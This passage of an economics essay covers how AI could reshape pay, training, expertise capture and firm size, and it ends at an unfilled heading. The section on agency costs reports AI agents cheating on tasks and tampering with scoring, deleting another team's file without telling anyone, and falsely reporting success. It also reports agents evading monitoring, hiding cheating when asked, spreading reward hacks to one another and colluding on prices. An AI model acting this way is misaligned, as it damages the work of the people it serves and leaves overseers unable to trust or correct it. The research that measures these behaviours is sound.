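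Turnover still matters among the people who know how to build models. Luis Garicano's essay *The AI Becker problem*, published in Silicon Continent, quotes an Anthropic cofounder who called pay packages of $100 million over four years "pretty cheap" compared with the value created.

### When the best performer never runs out of hours

Such pay resembles what the economist Sherwin Rosen described in 1981. The Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars* recounts his observation that the top performers in many professions earn far more than those just below them, although most customers would barely notice the difference in quality. Living Economics quotes his explanation that recording and broadcasting let one performance reach any number of people. Customers also don't accept several mediocre performances in place of one excellent one. The best performer can therefore serve most of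 the market.

Until now, this effect has been weaker in work where the performer must spend time on each customer. Suppose the best accountant saves each client $105 in tax and the second best saves $100. The best accountant has time for only 500 clients a year, and so can earn at most $2,500 more than the second best. Now suppose the two are AI agents that cost the same to run and compete for a million clients. The better agent's owner can charge each client up to $5 above the running cost and earn up to $5 million, while the other agent attracts no clients. Scarce compute limits how many clients agents can serve in total, but it doesn't leave clients for the second-best agent, because any chip that runs that agent could run the better one.

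The owner of the weights receives this income, but only while the lead lasts.

People can still become superstars by improving the copies. Garicano (2025) argues in *AI and the Future of Talent*, the slides for a talk, that AI turns small advantages in expert judgment into enormous value. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI is 7 million digital workers. If one researcher's better decision made each of them one cent an hour more productive, the gain over a 2,000-hour year would be $140 million. The researcher can ask for a share of that gain because the employer can't yet copy the researcher.

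### When an employer can keep a worker's skill

AI may soon let employers copy much of what their employees know. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI can turn tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words, into data that a firm can store and transfer. They conclude that people may have less reason to invest in their own skills.

One of their examples is a café manager who learns what the neighborhood likes. A manager who owns the café can still profit from that knowledge if the deal with the franchiser falls through. If the franchiser owns the café and has also captured the knowledge, the manager has no fallback.

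Their model, which is mainly about who should own a firm's assets, gives this conclusion only limited support. Central ownership removes the manager's fallback, but coordination by headquarters can make the manager's effort more valuable. If a manager working alone could achieve half of what the same effort adds in partnership with headquarters, central ownership weakens the incentive to learn only when coordination multiplies the value of that effort by less than 2.5. Above 2.5, central ownership strengthens the incentive, and this is also the range where the paper proves it is more efficient. However, the model assumes that the manager's effort remains useful, and there would be little effort left to reward if AI could learn the neighborhood's tastes by itself.

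Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, describe how a firm can capture a worker's expertise during ordinary work. A customer-support worker replaces an AI assistant's unsuitable reply with an approved exception for a customer in hardship. The firm logs the correction, saves it as an example for similar cases, uses it to adjust the model and carries the result over to the next assistant. The firm can find and delete the correction while it is a separate record, but once it has changed the model's weights, no reliable method can remove one worker's contribution. A worker who leaves still has the skill but no longer controls who uses it.

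Ekelhart and colleagues point out that workers who expect this may stop sharing what they know, although doing so may mean giving up the tools they need for their jobs. They propose that firms record who contributed what and let departing workers take the parts that contain no confidential information.

Such knowledge can be valuable to others. When more than 5,000 support workers received an assistant that had learned from the conversations of successful colleagues, their productivity rose by 15% on average, and novices and less skilled workers gained the most. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) interprets this as a collapse in the extra pay that experience brings. The result suggests that experience now makes less difference to output, but it concerns productivity rather than wages.

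### Apprenticeships when AI does the junior work

Most professionals learn their tacit skills from more experienced colleagues. Novices often can't afford to pay for this, and they can't borrow enough because a lender can't repossess a skill. *Relational knowledge transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2017) explains how a master instead teaches novices gradually, and they earn each new piece of knowledge with their labor.

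Suppose a fully trained lawyer produces $100,000 a year, the interest rate is 10%, and an apprentice hands over everything they produce to the master. An apprentice who produces $37,000 this year will trade it for knowledge that raises their yearly output by $3,700, because a permanent $3,700 a year is worth $37,000 at 10% interest. The apprentice's output therefore grows by 10% a year until training is complete. The master can speed this up by teaching something for free at the start, but then has less knowledge left to sell.

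| Apprentice's yearly output at the start | Length of apprenticeship | Master's profit before teaching costs (present value) |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 16.1 years | $322,000 |
| $37,000 | 9.9 years | $368,000 |
| $50,000 | 6.9 years | $347,000 |
| $80,000 | 2.2 years | $179,000 |

The master does best by starting the apprentice at 1/e (about 37%) of full output.

Now suppose AI can do, at almost no cost, anything that an apprentice producing less than $80,000 could do. Only an apprentice who starts above that level is useful, so the apprenticeship shrinks to about two years and the master's profit falls by half, which may no longer cover the cost of teaching. But AI may also make trained lawyers more productive. If they could produce $220,000 a year with its help, the best starting level would be about $81,000, just above what AI can do alone. Training would again take ten years, and the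 master would make about $809,000.

Under the general rule in Garicano and Rayo's *Training in the Age of AI*, an apprenticeship is sure to be at least as profitable as it was before AI if a fully trained person produces more than *e* (about 2.72) times as much as a novice who can barely outperform AI. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) instead compares a trained person using AI with AI alone, which gives nearly the same ratio. If the ratio is below *e*, an apprenticeship may still be profitable, but further progress in AI could end it.

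When firms lose the income from junior work, poaching also becomes a problem again. The essay in Silicon Continent notes that a law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract reviews, which repays the firm for training before the associate can leave. If AI does the reviews, a firm that still trains associates may lose them to a competitor before it recovers the cost. Governments can share that cost, as Singapore does by refunding up to 90% of wages during certified training.

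*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) shows that learning can suffer even if every novice still has a job. Suppose an economy has 100 experts and 100 novices, and an expert needs four novices to produce anything. The 25 best experts hire all the novices, who later become as skilled as their mentors. Machines then take over half of the novices' work, so each expert needs only two. The best experts let 50 novices go, and the next 25 experts hire them. Output rises because twice as many experts are producing, but half of the novices now have weaker mentors. If the top 25 experts have an average skill of 8 and the next 25 an average of 4, the next generation averages 6 instead of 8.

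The displaced novices would pay to stay with the best mentors, but wages can't fall below zero, and they can offer only their labor, which machines have made less valuable. The loss disappears if AI lets each top expert run two projects at once, because the best 25 could then train everyone again. Ide thinks the early evidence fits displacement better, since employment of young workers has weakened in occupations exposed to AI, but those data don't track who learns from whom.

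Firms could also give juniors harder work. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) argues that once AI does the routine tasks, juniors can become experts only by doing the hardest ones, and that firms must accept lower quality while juniors practice. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) suggests that juniors might start by supervising and correcting AI, but leaves open whether firms will pay for this change.

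Ide's result also assumes that novices must learn from people, whose time is limited. Copies with an expert's judgment could tutor every novice at once, and the gains among novice support workers suggest that AI can pass on good practice. But workers may perform better with an assistant without learning more themselves. In an experiment reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 engineers worked with a programming library that was new to them. Those with AI assistance scored 17% lower on tests of comprehension and debugging, and were not significantly more productive.

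### The temptation to skip learning

According to *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026), the engineers who handed the whole task to AI lost the most skill. The paper offers a reason why people might delegate against their own long-term interest. In its model, a junior researcher chooses between a short project that pays off now and a more valuable long one that pays off later. The researcher builds skill only by working without AI. Resisting an immediate reward also has a cost, which rises with the square of the reward.

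For example, suppose success has a present value of 100 on the short project and 150 on the long one. The researcher succeeds half the time unaided and 80% of the time with AI. Resisting an immediate reward of 50 costs 17.5, and resisting one of 80 costs 44.8. The table shows each option's value after subtracting this cost, excluding the future value of any skill the researcher gains.

| Option | Without access to AI | With access to AI |
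|---|---|---|
| Short project, unaided | 50.0 | 43.7 |
| Long project, unaided | 57.5 | 30.2 |
| Short project, using AI | – | 80.0 |
| Long project, using AI | – | 75.2 |

Without AI, the researcher chooses the long project. When AI becomes available, an impatient researcher uses it for the short project and learns nothing. A patient researcher still works without it to become skilled, but switches to the short project because AI has made waiting harder. AI can therefore do harm even if the researcher never uses it. If resisting temptation took no effort, having the option to use AI could not make the researcher worse off.

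AI can also encourage learning in this model. Skilled researchers can earn immediate rewards more easily, so they face more temptation, and some people stay unskilled to avoid it. With AI, unskilled people face as much temptation, or nearly as much, so those who had avoided learning may decide to learn after all. They end up more skilled but worse off than before.

Fudenberg and Levine suggest giving trainees access to AI in stages. The form of assistance also matters. In an experiment they cite, unrestricted access to AI lowered students' later exam results, while a carefully designed AI tutor could improve them.

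### Skills that become more valuable

Skills that complement AI may become more valuable. In the lecture slides *LAIbor Economics*, Autor (2026) distinguishes technology that removes the need for expertise, as in ride-hailing, from technology that removes the supporting tasks and leaves the expertise, as in accounting. In the two-task version of Restrepo's model, checkers' pay doubled while compute could do only the drafting. A student who expected this would have good reason to learn checking.

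The return also depends on how long it takes AI to acquire the skill. Suppose training costs $100,000 and raises a person's pay by $10,000 a year, so that repaying the cost takes ten years, even before interest. If AI learns the skill after five years and the extra pay disappears, the person loses half the investment. Becker's trainees could count on keeping the exclusive use of their skills, but people training today have to guess when AI will acquire theirs. That guess can discourage them from training long before AI has the skill.

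Future models may still need human experts to learn from. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that today's productivity gains come mainly from people who developed their judgment before AI existed, and may not last after they retire. If such people became scarce, developers would have reason to pay them more. An expert whose knowledge added $1 an hour to the output of 10,000 copies would be worth $20 million to the developer if each copy worked 2,000 hours. But if a hundred experts could supply the same knowledge, competition among them would push the payment down toward the value of the time they spend sharing it. The developer also needs to buy the knowledge only once, while an employer of human experts has to keep paying each of them.

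Workers may therefore develop too little of the expertise that AI needs. In *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai 2026), workers who rely on AI become more productive at first but may learn more slowly. They also lower the quality of the data that AI depends on, and they ignore this harm because it falls mostly on others. Workers in the model split into a highly skilled group and a low-skilled group that depends entirely on AI. A planner who took the damage to data into account would reduce AI use and make people better off overall, but could not eliminate the trap.

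## Whether firms grow larger or break up

A firm that can store what its workers know has less need to leave decisions to them, which could make a large firm easier to run. But AI agents can also find suppliers and negotiate with them, so there could be less need for large firms. Economists compare these effects by starting from the reasons firms exist.

### Why firms stop growing

Ronald Coase gave the standard explanation of firm size in 1937. Buying something takes effort beyond paying the price, because the buyer has to find a seller, agree on terms and check what arrives. A firm avoids some of these transaction costs by having managers direct employees, but management also has a cost, which rises as the firm does more. Coase concluded that a firm expands until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market.

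Suppose a company spends $1,000 on searching, bargaining and checking for each service it buys, on top of the price. Managing the first service in-house costs $10, the second $20, the third $30, and so on. The company will provide 100 services itself and buy the rest.

Later economists explained why managing becomes harder. One reason is agency cost, which is the loss that arises when one person acts on another's behalf, plus the spending on monitoring and incentives to limit that loss. If ten people share a project's reward equally, each gets only a tenth of the benefit from working harder, so someone has to monitor them or find a better way to pay them.

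Managers' limited attention also restricts how large a firm can grow. *Transformative AI and Firms*, by Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, describes the usual solution, which is to send only the hardest problems to the people with the most expertise. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, said in 1924, "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." A larger firm needs more layers of management, and information gets lost between them. If each layer passes on 90% of what matters, 73% survives three layers and 59% survives five.

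Ownership also affects how hard people work. Contracts can't cover every situation, and whoever owns an asset decides what happens to it when the contract doesn't say. A merger can therefore weaken the incentives of people whose assets the larger firm takes over. The café manager in the previous section, for example, has no fallback if the franchiser owns the café.

### Copying managers and teams

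Dwarkesh Patel argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* that copying would remove most of these limits. Copies of one AI chief executive could replace all of Google's 30,000 middle managers, review all its code and handle all its negotiations. They could also report what they learned to a central model with little loss of detail. Attention would still be scarce because each copy uses chips, but a firm could buy more of it. Patel thinks Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year on computing for its chief executive alone.

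An automated firm could also copy successful teams, including their habits of cooperation. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why excellent corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answers that corporations consist of people, who can't be copied. A company staffed by people can't assign one outstanding design team to a thousand projects, and the team's way of working may not survive when its members leave.

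Hadfield and Koh similarly observe that the obstacles to unlimited growth seem to be human. People communicate slowly and often can't explain what they know, whereas AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and what one learns can improve all the others. If each agent's work generates data that makes the next unit cheaper to produce, the largest firm has the lowest costs. Hadfield and Koh also describe a model in which firms can merge to combine capabilities or split to separate them. As organizing becomes cheaper in this model, the economy switches suddenly from many specialized firms to a few that operate across many industries.

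Copying alone does not explain which firm would win, because competitors can usually rent copies of the same model. Patel expects the advantage to come from private data and other intellectual property. General Motors could run copies as good as Tesla's engineers, but it would still lack Tesla's driving data.

Patel does not think the outcome must be a single giant firm. A firm needs profits and losses as an outside test of its internal plans, and it may lose touch with its market if it grows too large. Patel gives the whole picture only about a 25% chance of being roughly right.

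### When headquarters can hold local knowledge

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig formalize part of the case for larger firms, using the model from the previous section's discussion of incentives to acquire skills. Headquarters works with two café managers, who decide how much effort to put into learning their customers' tastes. No contract can specify this effort. The managers can work together only through headquarters, and the three later divide the profit according to what each would add to the possible partnerships among them.

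The division follows a rule called the Shapley value. Imagine that the three join the business in a random order, and each receives, on average, what they add on joining. A manager joins last a third of the time, and joins headquarters alone a sixth of the time. In the remaining half of cases, headquarters has not yet joined, so the manager can produce only what they could produce alone. A manager's reward for extra effort is therefore

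1/3 × its value with everyone + 1/6 × its value with headquarters only + 1/2 × its value alone.

The first term is the same whoever owns the cafés, since all the assets are available when everyone cooperates. To compare the others, let v be the value of the extra effort when the manager works with headquarters and only the manager's own café is available. Two more quantities determine the result:

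- λ (lambda) is the number by which the value of effort is multiplied when headquarters can coordinate both cafés. It is at least 1.
- α (alpha) is the fraction of v that a manager could achieve alone with their own café. It lies between 0 and 1.

If headquarters owns both cafés, the second term is λv/6 and the third is zero, because a manager without a café can't produce anything. If the managers own their cafés, the second term is v/6 and the third is αv/2. Central ownership therefore gives managers a stronger incentive when

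λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés. Above the threshold, central ownership strengthens everyone's incentives, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig prove that it produces more in total. Below the threshold, central ownership gives managers less reason to make an effort and headquarters more reason to invest, so either arrangement could be better.

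This assumes that headquarters can acquire the managers' knowledge. If it can't, a café is useless without the manager who understands its customers. Headquarters and one manager then gain nothing from the second café, and λ disappears from the comparison. The second term is v/6 under either form of ownership, but managers who own their cafés still have an additional αv/2, so local ownership is better whenever a manager can achieve anything alone. This was Friedrich Hayek's argument in 1945 for leaving decisions to the person on the spot.

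The next table uses v = $60 and α = 0.2, which puts the threshold at 1.6. It leaves out the first term.

| Situation | Manager's reward if headquarters owns the cafés | Manager's reward if managers own them |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge stays with the managers | $10 | $16 |
| Knowledge is transferable, λ = 1.3 | $13 | $16 |
| Knowledge is transferable, λ = 2 | $20 | $16 |

AI could also raise the threshold. If an independent café could use agents for its bookkeeping, purchasing and advertising, its manager could achieve more alone. Increasing α from 0.2 to 0.7 would raise the threshold from 1.6 to 3.1. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that it may become possible to transfer headquarters' knowledge to the branches, which can make local ownership workable where it was not before. They still expect central ownership to gain wherever decisions depend heavily on one another. The model can't show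 how common such cases are, because it includes no estimates of λ or α for any industry.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add limited attention. Suppose there are N cafés, and headquarters can process information about only K of them. If all the cafés are alike, central ownership is sure to be better when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α = 0.2, central ownership is justified only if coordination multiplies the value of effort by about 12 when headquarters can process ten cafés, by 2.4 when it can process 50, and by 1.2 when it can process all of them. More computing power therefore makes central ownership much easier to justify. The formula probably exaggerates this effect, because it assumes that managers of cafés that headquarters cannot process gain nothing from a partnership with it. If effort in those cafés kept its ordinary value v, the threshold with ten processed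 cafés would be about 3 instead of 12.

### Agents that deal with other firms

Agents may also reduce the cost of using markets, which Coase's rule compares with the cost of management. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity* that agents may soon learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that suppliers comply very cheaply. A person looking for a supplier might call five companies, while an agent could ask five hundred for quotes at once. Agents can also sustain long negotiations, so a firm could bargain with many suppliers in parallel and start months earlier. A company that employs its own designers because outside ones are hard to find and supervise might then hire outside designers by the project.

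Some of the saving disappears when everyone uses agents. If applying for a job takes no effort, employers receive far more applications and find it harder to choose. Sellers may also make their prices more confusing to defeat buyers' agents. Shahidi and colleagues recall that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers by making search easier, but this largely did not happen.

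*The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) makes a stronger case for smaller firms. Klein and Wieczorek both founded Mantix, which builds infrastructure for businesses that use agents, so they have a commercial interest in the future they describe. Their argument is about the cost of making many services work together. If every service must connect separately to every other, the number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of services. With a shared protocol, a common set of rules for exchanging requests and data, each service needs to connect only once.

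| Services | Connections if each pair needs one | Connections through a shared protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 10 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 1,000 |

Adding the 101st service takes 100 new connections in the first case and one in the second. Klein and Wieczorek predict that firms will therefore buy more work from small specialists, particularly in fields where knowledge quickly becomes outdated. A specialist in tax rules can spread the cost of keeping up with them over many clients, while a company with its own tax department pays the full cost.

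Someone still has to check the results. In the paper's model, a task that involves k suppliers costs

b × k^γ + d × q × k²

to verify, where b and d are cost constants. The first part is the cost of checking each supplier's work with reusable tests, and it grows slowly if γ is below one. The second part is the cost of checking that the suppliers' results are consistent with one another, and q measures how often that matters. Suppose b = d = $1, γ = 0.5 and q = 0.05. A task with four suppliers costs $2.80 to verify, while one with 16 suppliers costs $16.80, and $12.80 of that is for consistency. With more interdependence, the savings from the protocol could disappear.

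Klein and Wieczorek therefore expect firms to be smaller in research, analysis and other work that is easy to review or reverse, but not in settling payments or controlling safety-critical equipment. Their evidence so far is anecdotal. Developers say that connecting a new tool through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for agents, often takes about the same effort however many tools they already have. Klein and Wieczorek leave a systematic test to future work.

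### Which cost falls more

In the first example, the company adds services until the management cost of the last one equals the $1,000 cost of using the market. It therefore provides $1,000 divided by $10, or 100, services itself, and its size depends on the ratio of the two costs. The next table shows what happens when agents change either cost.

| Change | Cost of using the market | Rise in management cost with each service | Services inside the firm |
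|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | $1,000 | $10 | 100 |
| Market cost halves | $500 | $10 | 50 |
| Management cost halves | $1,000 | $5 | 200 |
| Both halve | $500 | $5 | 100 |
| Market cost falls 90%, management cost halves | $100 | $5 | 20 |
| Management cost falls 90%, market cost halves | $500 | $1 | 500 |

Agents could make business much cheaper to organize without changing the size of firms. Klein and Wieczorek concede that AI also lowers the cost of monitoring, reporting and passing on information within a firm, which by itself would favor larger firms.

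The argument about connections does not settle the matter either. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use almost the same arithmetic to support central ownership, since branches that all report to one headquarters also need only one connection each. A hub reduces the number of connections whether it is a standard shared by independent firms or the headquarters of a single company. A large company can also adopt the shared standard internally.

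Some costs do differ between keeping work inside a firm and outsourcing it. A firm may keep work inside to protect its secrets, because a supplier that learns how a product works can help a competitor copy it. Chatterji and colleagues (one of whom is OpenAI's chief economist) suggest that AI might become so good at uncovering secrets that keeping work inside no longer protects them. That would remove one disadvantage of outsourcing. If firms can still protect private data, as Patel assumes, this reason for larger firms remains.

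A supplier that builds a factory suited to one customer's product may fear that the customer will demand a lower price once the factory is finished. The customer can avoid this problem by owning the factory. AI agents might make ownership unnecessary by writing more complete contracts, but Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, asks who would sign a 20,000-page contract that no human can understand, and whether the signer should be liable for it. Courts would also need to know whom each agent represents. Until laws address these questions, agents may reduce the cost of working within firms sooner than the cost of complicated dealings between them.

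Established firms may have to change how they approve software and evaluate employees before they benefit much from agents. Bryan compares agents to the tractor, which raised farm productivity only after manufacturers had developed suitable plows, farms had grown larger and mechanics had become available. A new company can be organized around agents from the start, so small firms may gain first even if large ones eventually have lower costs.

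The number of firms could also become a poor guide to competition. Hadfield and Koh suggest that one seller might supply competing companies with agents that keep prices high. The companies would have separate owners and might each be small, but customers would pay as much as if the companies had merged.

### Whether copies have agency costs

The case for much larger firms relies heavily on Patel's claim that copies would have no interests that conflict with the company's. But training can leave copies with goals that differ from the company's, even if they have no personal reason to shirk. Hadfield and Koh compare this problem to an incomplete contract. Developers reward a model during training for results they can measure, and the model may learn to produce those results in ways the developers did not intend.

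Tests in late 2026 show that this happens often with some models and rarely with others. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios for each model. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent that had to free space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it. The table's rates for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian news report on the same test, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

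| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The scenarios are not a random sample of office work, so a firm can't use these figures to predict its own losses. Evidence from real use suggests that the problem also occurs outside test scenarios. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) covers 8,600 sessions in which agents wrote software. An agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of the sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent deleted a software test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the set.

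A firm can't rely on AI agents to admit cheating. In security tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), all five leading models tested cheated, and when asked about it afterwards they admitted it less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines cheating as breaking an explicit rule or going outside the permitted scope. AISI used another AI model to search the records for cheating and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds, because that model may have missed some cases.

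The cost of false reports depends on how easily the firm can check the agent's work. Suppose an agent falsely reports success in 2% of sessions, each false report costs the firm $500, and a check that always detects one costs $5. Without checks, the firm would lose an average of $10 a session, so it checks every session and has an agency cost of $5. If the rate fell to 0.8%, the firm would do better not to check, and its agency cost would be the average loss of $4. Better models can therefore reduce agency costs without being perfectly reliable.

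Firms that buy the same work from outside also face the risk that agents will cheat, since their suppliers use agents too. But a firm that runs the agents itself can read the full record of what they did, which a supplier may refuse to share. Unreliable agents could therefore give firms a reason to keep work in-house, even though such agents make a large firm harder to run.

People in the firm also add agency costs. Bryan expects employees to withhold information from an AI agent when the truth would hurt them. For example, workers might hide how much time a new component saves so that managers do not raise their targets. Employees will also try to influence the AI agent because its decisions will affect their careers. Patel's claim applies to a firm whose workers and managers are all copies, not to one where copies depend on people for information.

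### The same fault in every copy

A developer can correct a fault in every copy of a model, whereas a company has to train its employees one at a time. But until the developer corrects it, every copy has the fault. Hadfield and Koh warn that copied agents may make correlated mistakes, which do not cancel out. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that erased about $1 trillion from share prices in 15 minutes.

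Suppose a company has 1,000 branches, and each branch's manager has a 1% chance each year of making a mistake that costs $1 million. If the managers' mistakes are independent, the company can expect about ten a year and will almost never have more than 20. If the managers are copies that all make the same mistake under the same conditions, the company has no mistakes in 99 years out of 100 and loses $1 billion in the other. The average loss is $10 million a year in both cases, but a company with $200 million in reserve could cover the losses from independent mistakes and not the $1 billion loss.

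Real copies usually fall between these cases because they see different information and their answers vary randomly. The firm can also use several different models, but it then loses some of the smooth cooperation that Patel expects from identical copies. Buying from many suppliers would not help much if they all ran the same model.

Catalini and colleagues worry about blind spots when AI checks AI, and these are a particular problem among identical copies. If a reviewer misses 10% of errors, adding an independent reviewer who also misses 10% reduces the share that gets through to 1%, but adding a copy of the first reviewer might leave it at 10%.

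Copies can also learn to cheat from each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents running on six leading models. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Even after seeing an AI reviewer reject a cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. These results suggest that sharing everything copies learn, which Patel expects to benefit automated firms, would spread bad methods as well as good ones. A firm might have to keep some agents apart, much as companies separate auditors from the people whose accounts they check.

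### Shareholders and AI managers

Even if copies cooperated perfectly, they could still act against the owners. Patel thinks this conflict would worsen in an automated firm, because the AI managers would know almost everything about the business while the shareholders would know no more than they do today. In a human company, a dissatisfied employee or a rival executive may reveal what the chief executive is hiding, but copies with the same aim might have no reason to do so.

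Shareholders could hire AI auditors, preferably running on a different model from the managers. They could also compare the firm's profits with those of its competitors, which is one of the main ways owners detect problems. But this comparison would become less informative if copying allowed a few firms to take over most of an industry. Investors who expected this might prefer several smaller firms, even if one large firm would have lower operating costs.

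### Evidence on the size of firms

Earlier information technology has often helped headquarters take over local decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how Mrs. Fields Cookies introduced a system in the 1980s that determined when each shop mixed dough, what it baked and when it handed out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. Both companies gained an advantage from moving local knowledge to the center, as the model predicts, but because both are successes, they aren't evidence of how often such systems fail.

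US industries have also become more concentrated. The four largest firms in retail had less than 15% of sales in the 1970s and have more than 40% today. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter by 2017. Across the private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by five to eight percentage points since the late 1990s.

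Much of this change happened before capable agents existed, and information technology was not the only cause. Most of the rise in national retail concentration since 1990 came from chains opening stores in more places. When a national chain replaces a local one, the town has no fewer competitors, even though national concentration rises. Studies that compare firms and industries provide more direct evidence, finding that firms that invest heavily in information technology grow larger and that large investments in software tend to precede gains in market share. Successful firms may also have more money to spend on technology, so the investment may not have caused all of the growth.

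These firms grew mainly in sales rather than employment. Agents could widen that difference. A company running 100,000 copies would have enormous output even if it had only ten employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has predicted billion-dollar companies with only one person. Chatterji and colleagues point out that competitors could use the same cheap AI to imitate whatever such a founder builds, so these companies might not keep their profits for long.

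There is less evidence on outsourcing. Klein and Wieczorek mention studies that found information technology made organizations less centralized, the opposite of what happened at Walmart. They also write that online marketplaces for short-term work made it easier to find workers but did not replace ordinary firms. They argue this was because people still had to specify the work, monitor it and settle disputes. AI agents may now take over some of those tasks, so the limited effect of earlier marketplaces is weak evidence against more outsourcing in the future.

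## What agent experiments and labor data show

Online marketplaces for short-term work are convenient for studying agents as workers because clients post separate jobs, compare bids and judge the work they receive. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* describes AI-Work, a simulation in which language models compete for such jobs over 100 rounds.

### A simulated market for agents

In the standard version, clients offer up to 16 jobs a round, four for each of four skills, with budgets of about $4 to $10. Each round, an agent either bids or trains. A bidder can name prices for up to five jobs and win at most three. An agent that trains earns nothing that round but closes a tenth of the gap between its current skill and a perfect score, so a skill of 0.4 rises to 0.46.

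Nobody can see an agent's true skill, including the agent itself. Clients rely on a public reputation for each skill, which averages past results and gives recent ones more weight. The platform ranks bids by

reputation^0.6 × (price ÷ budget)^(−0.4)

and adds a little randomness. An agent whose reputation is a third higher can therefore charge 54% more and rank equally. The winner receives its full bid however well it does the job, but poor work lowers its reputation. The bidding decisions come from real models, but the work is imaginary. In the main experiments, the program calculates its quality from the agent's hidden skill.

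Eight language models from 2025 took part, along with two simple fixed strategies.

| Participant | Share of all earnings | Average winning bid, relative to budget | Rounds spent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0% | 55% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 74% | 1.9% |
| GLM-4.5 | 13.0% | 78% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.7% | 87% | 10.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 73% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 9.9% | 79% | 6.0% |
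| Kimi K2 | 9.6% | 76% | 12.0% |
| Fixed strategy: specialize | 7.1% | 91% | 20.8% |
| Fixed strategy: chase the largest budgets | 5.2% | 80% | 11.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.7% | 86% | 0.0% |

GPT-OSS-120B earned the most, by bidding far below clients' budgets, but earnings varied so much between runs that its lead over GPT-5 could be due to chance.

Prices fell over time under all ten sets of rules the researchers tried. On average, winning bids started at a little over 80% of the budget and ended at 71%. When the platform published the previous round's winning prices, agents undercut one another and bids ended at 61%. The researchers also conclude that this price competition discourages training, but the evidence is weaker, since training in the final rounds declined under only five of the ten sets of rules.

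The AI-Work simulation can't test whether competition pushes the price of agent work down to its running cost, because its agents cost nothing to run. They were still charging 61% of the budget at the end, probably because clients also cared about reputation and each agent could take only three jobs. Other rules can lead to quite different prices. In experiments the paper cites, language-model agents colluded on prices in one and started a price war in another. Human freelancers also undercut one another, bidding lower when they can see each other's bids.

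An owner's instructions can affect what a copy earns, even when its competitors have the same weights. In a further experiment, every language-model agent ran on GPT-5, but some received instructions to assess their own skills, study their rivals and plan ahead. These agents had an average market share of 14.3%, compared with 9.7% for agents told to reason step by step.

Real marketplaces for agents appeared in early 2026, and at least one lets agents hire other agents. New agents can join cheaply and the sites do little to verify quality, so clients may find it even harder to identify a good agent than a good human freelancer.

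### Whether one agent could take the whole market

The paper argues that a successful agent might "dominate a labour market in a monopolistic fashion", which no human worker could do. It bases this on an analogy with software, where a few companies often dominate. The simulation tests only a weaker claim, because the researchers capped the number of jobs an agent could do at once. In the market with eight models, the cap was three and clients offered about 13 jobs a round, so no agent could win more than about 23% of them.

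A separate set of runs used 100 agents that acted at random and measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone earns the same and close to one when a single agent earns everything. Raising each agent's limit from one job to eight increased inequality sharply when there were few kinds of work, because the agents with the best reputations could accept more jobs. With many kinds of work, agents found separate niches. The coefficient was 0.70 with one kind of work and 0.24 with 64. Even 0.70 is far from a monopoly, since it is the value that would result if 30 of the 100 agents shared all the work equally.

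The effect of capacity on inequality is a result of the simulation, although it depends on the rules for reputation. The simulation assumes that one agent could serve the whole market. This is reasonable for model weights, which can be copied, but serving a whole market would also take a great many chips. The simulation gives each agent its own reputation, while in a real market many firms could sell copies of the same model. One model could then do most of the work without any of those firms dominating the market, though the model's owner might dominate it.

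### Agents on real freelance projects

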